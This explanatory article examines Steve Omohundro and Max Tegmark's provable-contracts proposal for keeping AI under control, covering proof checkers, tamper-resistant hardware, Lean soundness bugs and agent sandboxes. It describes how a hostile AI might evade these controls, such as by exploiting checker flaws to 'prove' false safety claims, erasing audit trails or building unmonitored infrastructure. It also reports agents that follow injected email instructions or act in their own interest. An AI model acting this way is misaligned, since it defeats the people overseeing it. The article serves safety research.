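# Provable contracts: Steve Omohundro's proposal for machine-checked limits on AI actions

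## What did Omohundro propose, and why?

A provable contract is a device or protocol that carries out an action only after a small trusted program has checked a formal proof that the action obeys rules people set beforehand. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher and the founder of Beneficial AI Research, worked towards the idea for about a decade before setting it out with the MIT physicist Max Tegmark. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes these contracts as a way for humans to keep control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can think about as well as humans.

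A delivery drone, for example, could carry a sealed chip that holds one rule, to stay at least 100 metres from every building on a list. An AI system writes a new flight program and sends it to the drone with a proof that no combination of sensor readings can make the program steer closer than that. The chip checks the proof step by step, and the result doesn't depend on who built the AI or what its aims are. The drone loads the program if every step is valid, and stays on the ground if a step fails or no proof arrives.

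### Rules, proofs and checkers

The rule on the chip is a formal specification, which means it is written in a mathematical language precise enough that someone can prove compliance with it. For the drone it might be "for every time t and every listed building b, distance(position(t), b) ≥ 100". "Keep away from buildings" would be too vague because it doesn't specify how far or which buildings. A formal proof is a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule of inference. Here the axioms include a description of the drone and its program. The checker is a program that checks each step in order, which requires no knowledge of drones.

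The proposal depends on proofs being much easier to check than to find. A proof is a string of symbols, and an alphabet of k symbols gives kⁿ strings of length n, so blind search is hopeless for all but the shortest proofs. Checking a proof takes a single pass through the string. Tegmark and Omohundro point to Metamath, a proof system with a verifier that is about 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Omohundro's 2025 essay *Regulating AGI* cites another Metamath verifier with 708 lines, and a programmer can read either one in full.

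The AI has to find the proof, and it can narrow the search, for example by splitting the proof into lemmas. If a proof of 2n binary symbols splits into two lemmas of n symbols each, the search covers 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ candidates instead of 2²ⁿ. For n = 20, that is about two million instead of about a trillion. Tegmark and Omohundro expect language models to find such splits, since good programmers already break large programs into parts and keep an informal argument in their heads for why each part is correct.

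The "contract" half of the name comes from Nick Szabo, who proposed smart contracts in 1993 and published the idea in 1997. He meant agreements enforced by hardware or software in place of the law. Omohundro's slides, *Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2014), give the vending machine as a simple example. It takes coins and hands out the product and change, and its lockbox would cost a thief more to break into than he would gain. Most smart contracts now run on blockchains such as Ethereum, shared ledgers that many computers keep in agreement. Such a contract is a program, so its author has to spell out what it does in every situation. A provable contract, by contrast, contains only the constraint. The participants choose their own actions and must prove that those actions satisfy it.

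### How the idea took shape

In *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (2013 preprint, published 2014), Omohundro argued that designers will build systems that act approximately rationally, and that such systems tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, replicate and become more efficient whatever their goals. As a remedy, he proposed formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software. An excerpt, *We can build safe systems using mathematical proof* (2013), lists what early systems should provably do: run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, shut down reliably under specified conditions, and limit their self-improvement so that these constraints survive it. In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013), he proposed that these limited systems construct the safety proofs for a sequence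 of more powerful successors, much as a wooden form holds up a stone arch until it can stand.

Omohundro's proposal already included the small proof checker in 2013. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, had described a compiler that planted a backdoor invisible in the source code, so even a proof about the source code would miss it. Omohundro concluded that trust has to begin with something humans can inspect completely, and that proof checkers are short enough for this.

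In October 2014, Omohundro proposed smart contracts as the means of enforcement. In *Cryptocurrencies, Smart Contracts, and Artificial Intelligence*, Omohundro (2014) called them "a natural way to impose legal and safety constraints" on AI systems, and gave the example of self-driving cars that must obey the rules of the road. He described AI as translating sensor data into terms a contract can act on, such as whether the weather has been bad enough to trigger a farmer's insurance, and did not require it to prove anything.

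Omohundro's talk *Provably Safe AGI*, given at MIT on 7 May 2023, brought proofs and contracts together in a sketch of a "network of proven contracts". He called existing alignment methods (training meant to align a model's behaviour with human preferences) very important but too "soft" to guarantee safety. Machine theorem proving had also changed since 2014. Meta's HyperTree Proof Search could prove 82.6% of a held-out set of Metamath theorems, which made it plausible that AI systems would one day write the proofs that programmers find too laborious.

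In their September paper, Tegmark and Omohundro defined the proposal's terms. A provable contract uses secure hardware to check compliance with a formal specification before an action takes place. Provably compliant hardware is a physical device whose operation a provable contract governs. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key, and a GPU (the type of chip that runs most AI) that runs only programs that come with a proof. Such programs are called proof-carrying code, an idea from the 1990s. A provable meta-contract governs how people create or change other contracts. It might define a voting procedure for amendments or, at the highest level, encode basic human values that every contract must satisfy.

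Later work mostly explained the proposal and broadened it. The Future of Life Institute's *Steve Omohundro on Provably Safe AGI* (2023), a 6 October podcast from the nonprofit that Tegmark heads, covered tamper-proof hardware, whether anyone can formalise safety, and the risk of totalitarianism. In May 2024 a larger group placed the proposal inside a broader framework, "guaranteed safe AI". In a seminar talk that month, *Provable AI Safety* (2024), Omohundro named the laws of physics and mathematical proof as the only two guaranteed ways to constrain a powerful AGI. *Provable AI Safety* (2026) is a recording of the same talk, which was posted on the forum LessWrong on 23 February 2026.

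The 2025 essay extends the proposal to legal liability. Liability deters a company only if victims can find out whose product harmed them. Omohundro expects AGIs to prevent this, because they will be able to break into computers, erase audit records and hide their origins, and because anyone can already modify an open model on consumer hardware. He thinks human sign-off does not solve the problem, because people think too slowly to supervise such systems and anyone with the power to approve actions becomes a target for bribery or blackmail. He would instead have humans "define the loop" by writing the contracts. The essay also gives his clearest description of the mechanism, in which each participant submits an action with a proof and the contract executes the action if and only if the proof passes the check.

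### The assumed adversary

Tegmark and Omohundro assume that some AI will behave badly, or that a person will turn a capable one against others, whereas most safety work tries to make AI behave well. They expect every AGI to hack as well as the best human hackers, and they note that the weights of one Meta language model leaked within a week of the company sharing it with academics. In *Provably Safe AI*, a December 2023 talk, Tegmark (2023) concluded that guardrails that try to prevent harm are not enough against a superintelligent opponent, or a human using one, and that the harm has to be impossible.

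Their worked case is a bioterrorist attack, which they take from a report by the Center for AI Safety. A terrorist group uses an AGI to design a virus and the steps for manufacturing it. It hires a laboratory to synthesise the DNA, sends out AI-controlled drones to spread the virus over a city, and has social media bots broadcast its message. Tegmark and Omohundro put a gate at each stage:

- The design software releases no design without a proof that it is safe for humans.
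- Data-centre GPUs run only certified programs, and chip factories sell no GPU that lacks the safety checks.
- DNA synthesisers and drones do not operate without a proof of safety.
- Media accounts need a proof that a human is behind them.

The attackers need a design, a synthesised virus and a way to spread it, so a gate that holds at any one of these stages stops the attack. Some gates are much harder to specify than others. "Stay 100 metres away" is easy to write down, but nobody has a formal definition of a molecule that is safe for humans. Omohundro replies, in the comments under McCluskey's *Provably Safe AI* (2023), a review of the paper, that coarse constraints are enough to prevent the worst outcomes. He expects that the first contracts would probably be digital versions of existing rules, such as those of the US Centers for Disease Control for biohazard laboratories.

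The proposal doesn't require trust in the AI's motives, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who wrote it. If a hostile AI submits a correct proof, its program obeys the rule, and if the proof is wrong, the checker rejects it. Under the 2023 paper's proposal, AI may therefore write the code and the proof, but not the checker.

In 2013 Omohundro was more cautious. He wanted designers to also choose a system's goals so that it would "want" to obey its constraints, because a system with a motive to break them would look for situations in which the proof's assumptions were false. By 2023 he thought it was a mistake to depend on trustworthy AI, because so many groups build models and strip out their safety features. That seems right in today's world, but a system could still look for situations in which the assumptions are false, so safety now depends entirely on the quality of those assumptions.

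The validity of a proof doesn't depend on the motives of the AI that writes it, but someone also has to write the specification. McCluskey expects that to take an AI too, which people would then have to trust. Tegmark and Omohundro would keep humans in charge of this step, with AI assistance. A contract also constrains only the devices it governs. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 LessWrong post, remarked that an AGI trying to take over could build its own infrastructure underground or off the planet. Omohundro replied that the issue was "potentially huge", and that the risk is highest before all AIs run on proven infrastructure.

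### The "only path" argument

The subtitle of the 2023 paper calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI". The argument for this claim starts from Gödel's completeness theorem of 1929, not his better-known incompleteness theorems.

1. If a statement is true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms, then there is a proof of the statement from those axioms.
2. So if a safety property has no proof, some structure satisfies the axioms and violates the property.
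3. Even the largest computers have finitely many states. Tegmark and Omohundro infer that a safety property without a proof must be one that somebody can violate.
4. A sufficiently powerful AGI may well find the way, and a malicious one will use it.
5. Humanity therefore needs technology for which safety proofs exist. It also needs the proofs written out, because an adversary can manufacture evidence and manipulate beliefs but cannot prove a falsehood.

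Step 3 is correct for a finite machine with a complete description, even without appealing to Gödel, because every state the machine can reach can be listed. Either the list includes an unsafe state, and the route to that state is the attack, or it doesn't, and the list proves that the machine is safe.

Descriptions of real devices are incomplete. If the axioms omit a fact that keeps a device safe, the property has no proof even though nobody can violate it. In that case, the structure in step 2 exists in mathematics but matches no actual machine. The opposite error, where a property is proved but can still be violated, is more dangerous. Omohundro wrote in 2013 that "theorems are only as good as the models they are based on", and gave an example. Researchers had extracted a secret decryption key from one virtual machine by running another on the same computer and watching for traces in the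 processor's instruction cache. The formal model treated the two machines as separate and did not include the cache.

The other problem is the length of proofs. A machine with m bits of memory has up to 2ᵐ states. At 300 bits, which is less than 40 bytes, that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so a proof that lists every state exists but is too long to write down. A shorter proof may or may not exist. A failed search for one is therefore weak evidence of a hole, and if there is a hole, an attacker may need just as long a search to find it. McCluskey thought the "only path" section went "a bit too far" for a related reason. Its argument works if people ask for exactly the safety properties they need and search for proofs with unlimited computing power. If they ask for something stricter than they need, the absence of a proof does not show that the system is dangerous.

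*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) presents a theorem about what happens without the assumption of finiteness. An AI submits programs to a gatekeeper, which admits a program only on finite evidence that a machine can check. Programs may run for any length of time, and the only rule is that they must never perform one forbidden operation, "opening the safe". Any computation can be turned into the program "run this computation, and if it ever stops, open the safe", which is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. A rulebook that certified every safe program would therefore give a proof, for every endless computation, that it never stops. Computations that do stop can be identified by running them until they stop, so such a rulebook would make it possible to solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable. One such program looks for an even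 number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes and opens the safe if it finds one. Certifying it means proving Goldbach's conjecture, which was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote.

He also constructs, for any sound rulebook, a safe program that the rulebook cannot certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound rulebook can never yield that certificate, so the search never ends and the safe stays shut. The program is hardly longer than the rulebook's verifier. It is a counterexample to "no certificate, therefore a flaw", at least for programs with no limit on their running time. Restoring the limit makes the inference valid again, but Pérez-Acle proves that a checker which is always right about programs with m bits of memory needs on the order of 2ᵐ steps for some of them.

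The theorem weakens the argument for provable contracts much more than it weakens the contracts themselves. A contract refuses any program that lacks a proof, so it never has to sort all programs into safe and unsafe, and its only mistakes are refusals of safe programs. If a hostile AI submits one of Pérez-Acle's awkward programs, the contract refuses it. Such programs also seem to be rare unless someone writes them deliberately. In his simulation of 2.2 million random short programs, about 1.6% were unsafe, and a trial run of 128 steps exposed every program known to be unsafe.

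Omohundro had answered the older form of this objection in August 2024, under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He wrote that "we don't need to verify general software", because engineers can design their systems so that verification is possible. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge argued similarly in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, which concerns an earlier paper whose construction Pérez-Acle reuses. Many popular summaries had presented that paper as proof that complex AI systems must have unintended consequences, and the response argues that it does not show this. Pérez-Acle's own results are consistent with the reply, since a gatekeeper can meet all its obligations if some checkable list contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse.

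The reply is logically sound, but it is still unclear whether the programs people want can fit on such a list. Tegmark and Omohundro accept a large restriction. They expect that powerful deployed systems will generally not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify, and that AI will instead rewrite what the networks have learned as conventional code. McCluskey noticed that this makes training the networks a problem, because they have to run before anyone has proved anything about them, and the GPUs in the proposal would not run unproven code.

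## How would a provable contract decide whether to allow an action?

The contract deals only with the finished program and its proof, regardless of how the AI arrived at the program. People first set the formal specification. The AI then submits an action, which can be a single command or a whole control program, with a proof that it meets the specification. The checker verifies the proof and compares its last line with the specification, because a valid proof of some other statement would not show that the action meets the specification. If both checks succeed, the secure hardware carries out exactly the action in the proof; otherwise, it refuses.

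Checking a proof is easier than finding one. A verifier can be written in a few hundred lines of Python, and an operating system can record which proofs it has already checked, so each program needs only one check. Some contracts need almost no proof and mainly check for a cryptographic signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can verify. For example, a DNA synthesiser could require a biosafety board's signature on every sequence.

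A refusal is harmless if the device is a lock, which stays shut, or a DNA synthesiser, which stays idle, but it may not be if the device is a drone in flight, which keeps moving.

### A drone and a wall

The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. A drone flies straight towards a wall at the 100-metre mark, and the example begins when it is at 60 metres. Its position is x, its speed is v, and its brakes can slow it by b = 5 m/s². It needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so the contract requires that

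x + v²/(2b) ≤ 100.

The left side is the drone's stopping point, the place where it would come to rest if it braked fully from now on.

| State of the drone | x (m) | v (m/s) | Stopping point (m) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 10 | 70 | |
| After one second of acceleration at 2 m/s² | 71 | 12 | 85.4 | allowed |
| After a further second of acceleration | 84 | 14 | 103.6 | refused |
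| After a second of full braking instead | 80.5 | 7 | 85.4 | allowed |

A rule based only on position would permit the second acceleration because the drone would still be 16 metres short of the wall, even though it could no longer stop in time. Full braking doesn't change where the drone will stop, because its stopping distance shrinks by exactly as much as it moves forward. A drone that satisfies the inequality therefore always has at least one safe action, which is to brake fully.

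That doesn't guarantee that the drone will take it. If the contract refuses the second acceleration and the drone simply flies on at 12 m/s, it hits the wall in under three seconds. Checking single moves covers only the moves checked so far. A proof about the whole control program can cover all of them before take-off. Suppose the program accelerates for a second at 2 m/s² if the new stopping point would be at most 100, and otherwise brakes until the drone stands still. The proof goes by induction:

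1. At the start the stopping point is 70, which is within the limit.
2. Suppose it is within the limit at the beginning of some second. If the program accelerates, its own test keeps the stopping point within the limit at the end of that second. The stopping point only moves forward during acceleration, so it stays within the limit throughout. If the program brakes, the stopping point doesn't move.
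3. The stopping point is therefore within the limit at every moment of the flight, however long it lasts. The drone is never beyond its stopping point, because v²/(2b) is never negative, so it never passes the wall.

A proof can show that a system will never do something, while a simulation would have to run forever to show the same thing. Omohundro illustrates this with a weight on a spring, which obeys the equation m d²x/dt² = −kx. One can simulate its motion moment by moment, but one can also prove that its total energy E stays constant. The weight can therefore never swing further than √(2E/k) from its resting position.

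Now suppose the real brakes can slow the drone at only 2 m/s². After the first permitted acceleration, the true stopping point is 71 + 144/4 = 107, so the drone hits the wall at about 5 m/s even though it brakes as hard as it can. Every step of the proof is still valid, but the world model contained the false statement b = 5. The world model is the mathematical description of reality that the proof takes as its premise.

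Omohundro's remedy is to reason with ranges that are guaranteed to contain the real values, and to prove that no value in the range leads to an unsafe state. A contract that assumed only that the brakes could slow the drone by at least 2 m/s² would have refused the first acceleration. The drone would fly more slowly under such a contract, and someone would still have to find a lower limit that the brakes will meet in the actual flight.

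### Amendments, groups and limits on AI hardware

A provable meta-contract applies the same procedure to changes in other contracts. The proof has to show that the new version of a contract meets a standing requirement. If the drone's meta-contract requires every version to keep the drone from passing the wall, it allows an amendment that lowers the limit from 100 metres to 90, since x ≤ 90 implies x ≤ 100. It rejects any amendment that raises the limit to 110, whoever proposes it. Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest a meta-contract that requires other contracts to obey local laws, which would be far harder because somebody would have to formalise the laws first.

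One contract can also bind several parties, as in Omohundro's examples of negotiations, auctions, marketplaces and elections. In an auction, each bidder might prove that its deposit covers its bid, and the auctioneer might prove that the winning bid is the highest. A more ambitious use is to resolve social dilemmas, where each party gains by acting selfishly although all would do better by cooperating. A contract could let each party act only if the others accept the same limit, or make each pay for the harm it does to outsiders. Tegmark and Omohundro think that networks of such contracts could eliminate social dilemmas completely. This seems too optimistic, because the parties must first agree to the contract, and those who profit most from selfishness have the least reason to agree to it.

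Parties that don't trust each other may also want to keep secrets. A zero-knowledge proof lets a checker verify that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, so a drone maker could show that its program obeys the rule without disclosing the program. Omohundro also values these systems for compression, because they turn a long proof into a short certificate that a contract can verify. He notes that people call all such systems "zero-knowledge", though only some of them hide information.

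Several applications in the 2023 paper need hardly any proving:

- A program could carry an expiry date, after which compliant hardware with its own clock would not run it.
- A chip with a location sensor could work only in permitted places, which would make it useless to smugglers.
- A GPU could need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep running, an idea that Tegmark and Omohundro credit to Anthony Aguirre. A regulator might issue tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them among its machines.

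A regulator could slow AI systems down by issuing fewer tokens. If the tokens also expire quickly, it could stop every system that depends on them by issuing none. Tegmark and Omohundro compare this to bacteria bred to need a rare chemical, so that they die if they escape from the laboratory. Rules about a date, a place or a token balance are easy to write because nobody has to define "harm". But they are only as reliable as the clock, the location signal and the secrecy of the issuer's key.

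### Errors in the checker

Tegmark and Omohundro write that people need to understand only the specification and the verifier. The trusted base, which is everything that must work as assumed for the guarantee to hold, is larger. A 300-line verifier in Python also needs a Python interpreter, an operating system and a processor, none of which a person could read in an afternoon.

The verifier can also contain errors. Omohundro's essay names Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, as suitable for writing contracts. A small core program in Lean, the kernel, checks every proof. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. The kernel accepted it although it was wrong. According to the developers' account, quoted by the forum user skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness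 bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof three days later to a short proof of "False", a statement that can never hold. The developers published a fix one hour after his report. Every statement follows from a false one, so a hostile AI could use a flaw like this to "prove" that any action is safe.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that the disproof also got past Nanoda, an independent checker for Lean proofs. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), Nanoda had a different flaw, and a single proof could exploit both flaws.

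More cases followed within weeks. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a nonsensical proof that Lean marked as correct because of an error in a text-handling function outside the kernel. The security company found the error while using an AI model to review code. The 14 September release from Lean (2026) fixed three more flaws that could let false theorems through, all found when developers used AI to attack the system. Nanoda also accepted one bogus proof from this period, though Lean's developers believe another checker, lean4lean, would have rejected it.

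These errors are a bigger concern for Lean than for the small Metamath verifiers, which have far less built in and so fewer places for a mistake. But Machine Logic points out that people have found such bugs in many other proof assistants, including Isabelle. An obvious precaution is to run several independent checkers and act only if they all agree. Lean's notes support this, since some kernel flaws get past its standard procedure for untrusted proofs unless an external checker also runs. However, Kumar's disproof shows that two checkers may not be enough.

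AI also helps the defenders if they find the flaws first and can still repair them. Programmers can patch Lean in an hour, but a chip sealed inside a drone can receive a patch only if it has an update mechanism, which then becomes part of the trusted base.

### Unproved assumptions in cryptography

Checking an ordinary proof requires no cryptography, but signatures, tokens and compressed certificates all depend on it. Cryptographers usually prove conditional statements, for example that anyone who can forge a certain signature can also solve a certain mathematical problem quickly. They assume the problem is hard, mostly because many capable people have failed to solve it. Accepting compressed certificates therefore weakens the original argument for proofs. An AI can't prove a false statement, but it could forge a certificate for one if it found a fast way to solve the underlying problem.

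In *Provably Safe AI*, a 2024 list of projects, Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro look forward to AI that redesigns cryptographic protocols and removes their weaknesses. That would help, but most new protocols would rest on unproved assumptions too. A commenter who had worked on provable security in cryptography doubted the timetable, because that field had needed decades to define and refine concepts that seemed much simpler.

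A designer can avoid most of this risk by fixing the rule permanently in the chip and requiring the full proof. The drone in the example needs nothing more, but its owners could not then amend the rule, use remote shutdown, or keep the program secret from the chip.

### Attacks on the hardware

Anyone who owns a device can try to open it, so Tegmark and Omohundro's main defence is tamper detection, with sensors for temperature, electric and magnetic fields, radiation, acceleration and pressure. A precise contract would state when the device warns the rest of the network and when it erases its cryptographic keys. If someone broke in, some devices would also destroy dangerous chemicals or biological material. Tegmark and Omohundro accept that an attacker with enough energy can probably wreck any hardware, but they want to ensure the attacker gains nothing by it. They also acknowledge that someone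 who only wants to disable devices can set off the sensors deliberately.

Erasing the key keeps an intruder from copying it, but it disables a machine only if the machine's moving parts can't run without that key.

Tamper sensors can't detect some known attacks. In a Row Hammer attack, ordinary software reads memory in a pattern that flips bits in neighbouring cells, and attackers can use this to extract keys. Omohundro thinks the attackers are winning against the people who design countermeasures. He also cites Sinkclose, a flaw in AMD processors going back to 2006 that allows infections that are almost impossible to remove. The 2023 paper mentions that someone could hide a component in a chip during manufacture to eventually open a backdoor.

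Omohundro treats such cases as reasons for more proof. For Row Hammer, he proposes formally modelling the physics of the memory chip, describing every dangerous access pattern, and having AI write programs that provably avoid those patterns. A contract could then require this proof along with the others. The method protects only against weaknesses that somebody has discovered and modelled, and Omohundro himself says that any formal security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers.

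That class is hard to specify even for simple devices. Goldhaber and Omohundro's list includes a provably unpickable mechanical lock. A reader asked whether a key-shaped electronic probe with adjustable cuts and pressure sensors would count as a pick. Omohundro responded by changing the design so that the part of the lock an attacker can reach contains no information about the correct key. This is a good answer because it removes the need to list every tool an attacker might use.

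### Is this the machine in the proof?

Andrew Dickson raises a more basic problem in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, which is that a proof is about a design, and a physical machine may not match it. Suppose a DNA synthesiser comes with a valid proof that it can't make harmful DNA. A buyer can't easily tell whether the machine matches the design down to the wiring, without a backdoor or a manufacturing defect. An inspector might have to take it apart to check, and anyone with that much access could also tamper with it. The problem is worse for an AI service on the internet, since its users never see the machine. Dickson concludes that guarantees about deployed systems will require intensive and continuous physical inspection, which he doubts the leading AI companies would accept.

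In reply, Tegmark and Omohundro propose protecting the factory, recording each device's history after it leaves, and designing hardware so that inspectors can detect dangerous changes. Other groups are looking for ways to verify AI systems without revealing everything about them. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* acknowledges that current AI technology has no trustworthy way to do this while protecting privacy, and proposes building one into the hardware. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes an event where speakers discussed zero-knowledge proofs, repeating computations to confirm the results, and analog sensors.

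Omohundro's essay has a better answer for cases where the product is information. If an untrusted computer in an untrusted country returns a program with a proof that it meets the specification, the customer can check the proof at home and has to trust only the computer that does the checking. This addresses much of Dickson's worry about internet services, at least when the customer can state precisely what a correct result is.

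It doesn't help with drones and DNA synthesisers, because those machines do the harm themselves. A chip can show that it is present by signing messages with a built-in key, but the signature can't show what the chip is connected to. Dickson is probably right that someone has to inspect physical devices. If tamper detection worked as Tegmark and Omohundro hope, a thorough inspection at the factory might replace some later ones.

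## How does the proposal extend proof-carrying code, and what has been built?

The core idea of a provable contract, that a host runs code only after checking a proof, dates from the 1990s. The host was then an operating system's kernel, the part with full control of the machine. Developers sometimes want to run part of a program inside the kernel because it runs faster there, but a single stray memory write can crash the whole computer.

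Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, solved this problem for packet filters, small programs that select which incoming network packets to pass to an application. The kernel publishes a safety policy. A filter may read only the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, and may write only to the scratch area. It must leave certain registers unchanged and jump only forwards, which guarantees that it stops. The supplier writes the filter in machine code and attaches a proof that it obeys the policy. The kernel checks the proof once, when it loads the filter, and then runs the filter at full speed.

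The kernel works out for itself what the supplier has to prove. It goes backwards through the code, instruction by instruction, and derives the statement that must be true for the code to be safe. In one of Necula and Lee's examples, a program may use its own entry in a kernel table. The entry consists of a tag at address r and a data word at r + 8, and the program may change the data only if the tag is not zero. Their program computes r + 8 and later finds the tag by subtracting 8 again, so the kernel derives

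readable(r + 8) and readable(r + 8 − 8) and (if the word at r + 8 − 8 is not 0, then writable(r + 8)).

The proof has to show that r + 8 − 8 = r before it can use what the policy guarantees about r. This holds whenever r is a valid register value, but it needs proving because the processor's arithmetic wraps around at 2⁶⁴. If someone tampers with the code, the kernel will normally derive a different statement, which the old proof doesn't prove. If the old proof does prove the statement derived from the altered code, that code is safe too.

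The four filters they tested, on a 175 MHz processor, gave these results:

| The filter accepts | Instructions | Code and proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| Internet packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| Internet or address-lookup packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| Packets for one TCP port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

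The proofs were about three times as long as the code, and the checker was about five pages of C. The standard alternative, the BSD Packet Filter, checked each filter while it ran and was about ten times slower. For the last filter in the table, the faster speed had made up for the time spent on the proof after 1,200 packets, little more than a second of traffic on the university network used for the measurements.

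Necula and Lee used a theorem prover that they described as a toy. It generated the proofs in 5 to 10 seconds, but sometimes got stuck until a programmer added another fact about arithmetic. They called automatic proof generation one of the most serious obstacles to wider use.

Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) applied the method to a program that uses a loop to add up the numbers in a list. For a loop, the supplier also has to state an invariant, a fact that is true at the start of every pass. The invariant here is that one register holds a well-formed list and another holds an integer. The proof works by induction, as in the drone example, and also shows that the result has the right type. Necula also explains that a digital signature is not enough because it only shows who produced the code, and even trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously.

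### From code to actions

Omohundro keeps this division of labour, and he and Tegmark argue that proof-carrying code can now go far beyond its original uses because machine learning can find proofs too complex for people to create. The proposal moves the check from loading a program to taking an action, such as synthesising DNA, and the rule covers effects in the world instead of memory. Necula and Lee's world model only had to describe some of one processor's instructions, which its designers had already specified, whereas nobody has a comparable description of the wind or the human immune system.

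In proof-carrying code, the owner of a computer wants the kernel's check to work because it protects his own machine. A provable contract mostly protects other people, and the owner of the hardware, such as a drone, may be the attacker. Omohundro's proposal therefore requires tamper-resistant devices, which proof-carrying code did not require.

The proofs would also come from a different source. A compiler can record why each step is safe as it translates a program, because it chose the steps. An AI would have to find a safety proof for each action it proposes, perhaps within seconds.

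### Proofs that opened doors

The closest precedent is an access-control system that Appel and Felten built in *Proof-carrying authentication* (1999). Its logic is so expressive that no procedure can decide every question in it, so the host can't always work out on its own whether to allow a request. Users therefore submit a proof with the request, and the host only has to check it.

Suppose a door should open for anyone a professor has authorised. A student's phone could send the lock the professor's signed authorisation and a short proof that the door's rule and the authorisation imply that the door may open. If the professor has let a colleague authorise people too, the proof gets longer, but the lock needs no new software.

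Carnegie Mellon University tried this on real doors with a system called Grey, in which phones supplied the proofs. *Device-enabled authorization in the grey system* (Bauer, Garriss and colleagues, 2005) describes work under way to equip more than 65 doors on two floors of offices. According to Bauer's talk *Grey*, about 30 people used the system every day to open their offices and log in to computers, and they could change their own access rules on the spot, even in response to a refusal. *Lessons learned from the deployment of a smartphone-based access-control system* (Bauer, Cranor and colleagues, 2007) describes failures, misunderstandings and unintended uses.

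Grey is probably the nearest thing to a provable contract that people have used in daily life, because it required a proof before a physical lock would open. But the proof established only that someone had given permission, not what the visitor would do inside. A DNA synthesiser that checks for a biosafety board's signature likewise confirms only permission. A contract that keeps a drone away from a wall requires a proof about the consequences of the drone's actions, which is much harder.

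### An agent that has to prove each step

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, October 2026) applies the idea to AI agents, language models that act through tools such as email and payment services. In its design, the agent runs inside a closed environment called the Airlock and can affect the outside world only through the contract's tools. The Airlock carries out a tool call only if a valid proof shows that the contract will hold throughout the call.

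In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The agent may commit at most €2,000, send the passport only to the consulate, and book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. The ratings come from an AI model that both sides chose in advance. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee.

The agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The hotel has no rating yet, so no valid proof exists and the Airlock refuses. Later, the agent follows instructions in a malicious email and tries to send the passport to an unknown address. The Airlock refuses again. It blocks both actions without detecting the self-interest or the trick. Once the agent can prove that it has booked the hotels and that the consulate has granted the visa, the Airlock pays the fee without asking the family.

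As in the 1996 system, the host works out what the other side must prove. Each tool comes with a model of everything that could happen during a call. Write C for the contract and D(s, s′) for "the call can lead from state s to state s′". The agent must then prove that

for every s′, if D(s, s′) then C(s′),

and must do so for every starting state s that satisfies the contract and fits what the agent can see. It must also prove that at least one such s′ exists. Without that condition, a call that the model doesn't cover would pass automatically, because any claim about all members of an empty set is true.

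The world may change while the agent is looking for a proof, so the proof has to remain valid for a stated number of further steps, after which it expires. Between calls, the Airlock runs its own control routine, which can end the contract and refund the family before the deadline. A drone contract would need a similar routine, such as automatic braking.

The people who write such a contract state only what must remain true, which is also how Omohundro wants to divide the work. With an ordinary list of permitted actions, they would have to show in advance that every action on the list is safe in every situation. Ciliberto and colleagues present their system as a development of guaranteed safe AI, a framework that Omohundro and Tegmark helped write.

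Ciliberto and colleagues have proved in Lean that the contract holds for any agent, however hostile. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the tools behave as modelled and that the agent can't get around the Airlock. So far the theory covers one agent under one contract. The hotel ratings are also a weak point, because the contract treats the rating model's output as true, and a hotel could write its description to get a better rating. It is not yet known whether agents could do useful work under such contracts. The researchers leave three questions to future evaluations: whether contracts capture what people want, whether agents find proofs in time, and how much overhead the system adds.

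*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler design in which the agent writes no proofs. People review a set of rules written in Lean, and a guard program decides whether each tool call obeys them. A single proof, checked in advance, shows that the guard always decides correctly. The tests used five fairly small language models in simulated customer service for a shop, an airline and a telecoms company. At least 33 forbidden calls took effect without the guard, and none did with it. When the guard explained its refusals, task success was 70.9% instead of 72.7%, but the difference was not significant.

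In a second test, which used malicious instructions, direct attacks succeeded 57.9% of the time without the guard and 5.9% with it, but success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. The agents in this test were allowed to read records but not to change anything, and many legitimate tasks require changes.

A computer can check directly whether an action follows a rule such as "the customer must confirm the purchase", so requiring a proof from the agent adds nothing. Proofs are useful when a rule is too hard to decide directly, which is probably the case for many of the physical effects Omohundro has in mind.

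### A proved checker for the Linux kernel

Linux's eBPF, a descendant of the BSD Packet Filter, lets users load small programs into the kernel. The kernel analyses each program first and rejects any it can't show to be safe, including some that are safe. For example, a program might write two records into an 800-byte buffer. The first takes up u bytes, and the second starts at byte u and takes up at most 800 − u, so it can't go past byte 800. But the kernel tracks the second record's start and length separately, as two numbers between 0 and 800. Their sum could be as high as 1,600, so the kernel rejects the program.

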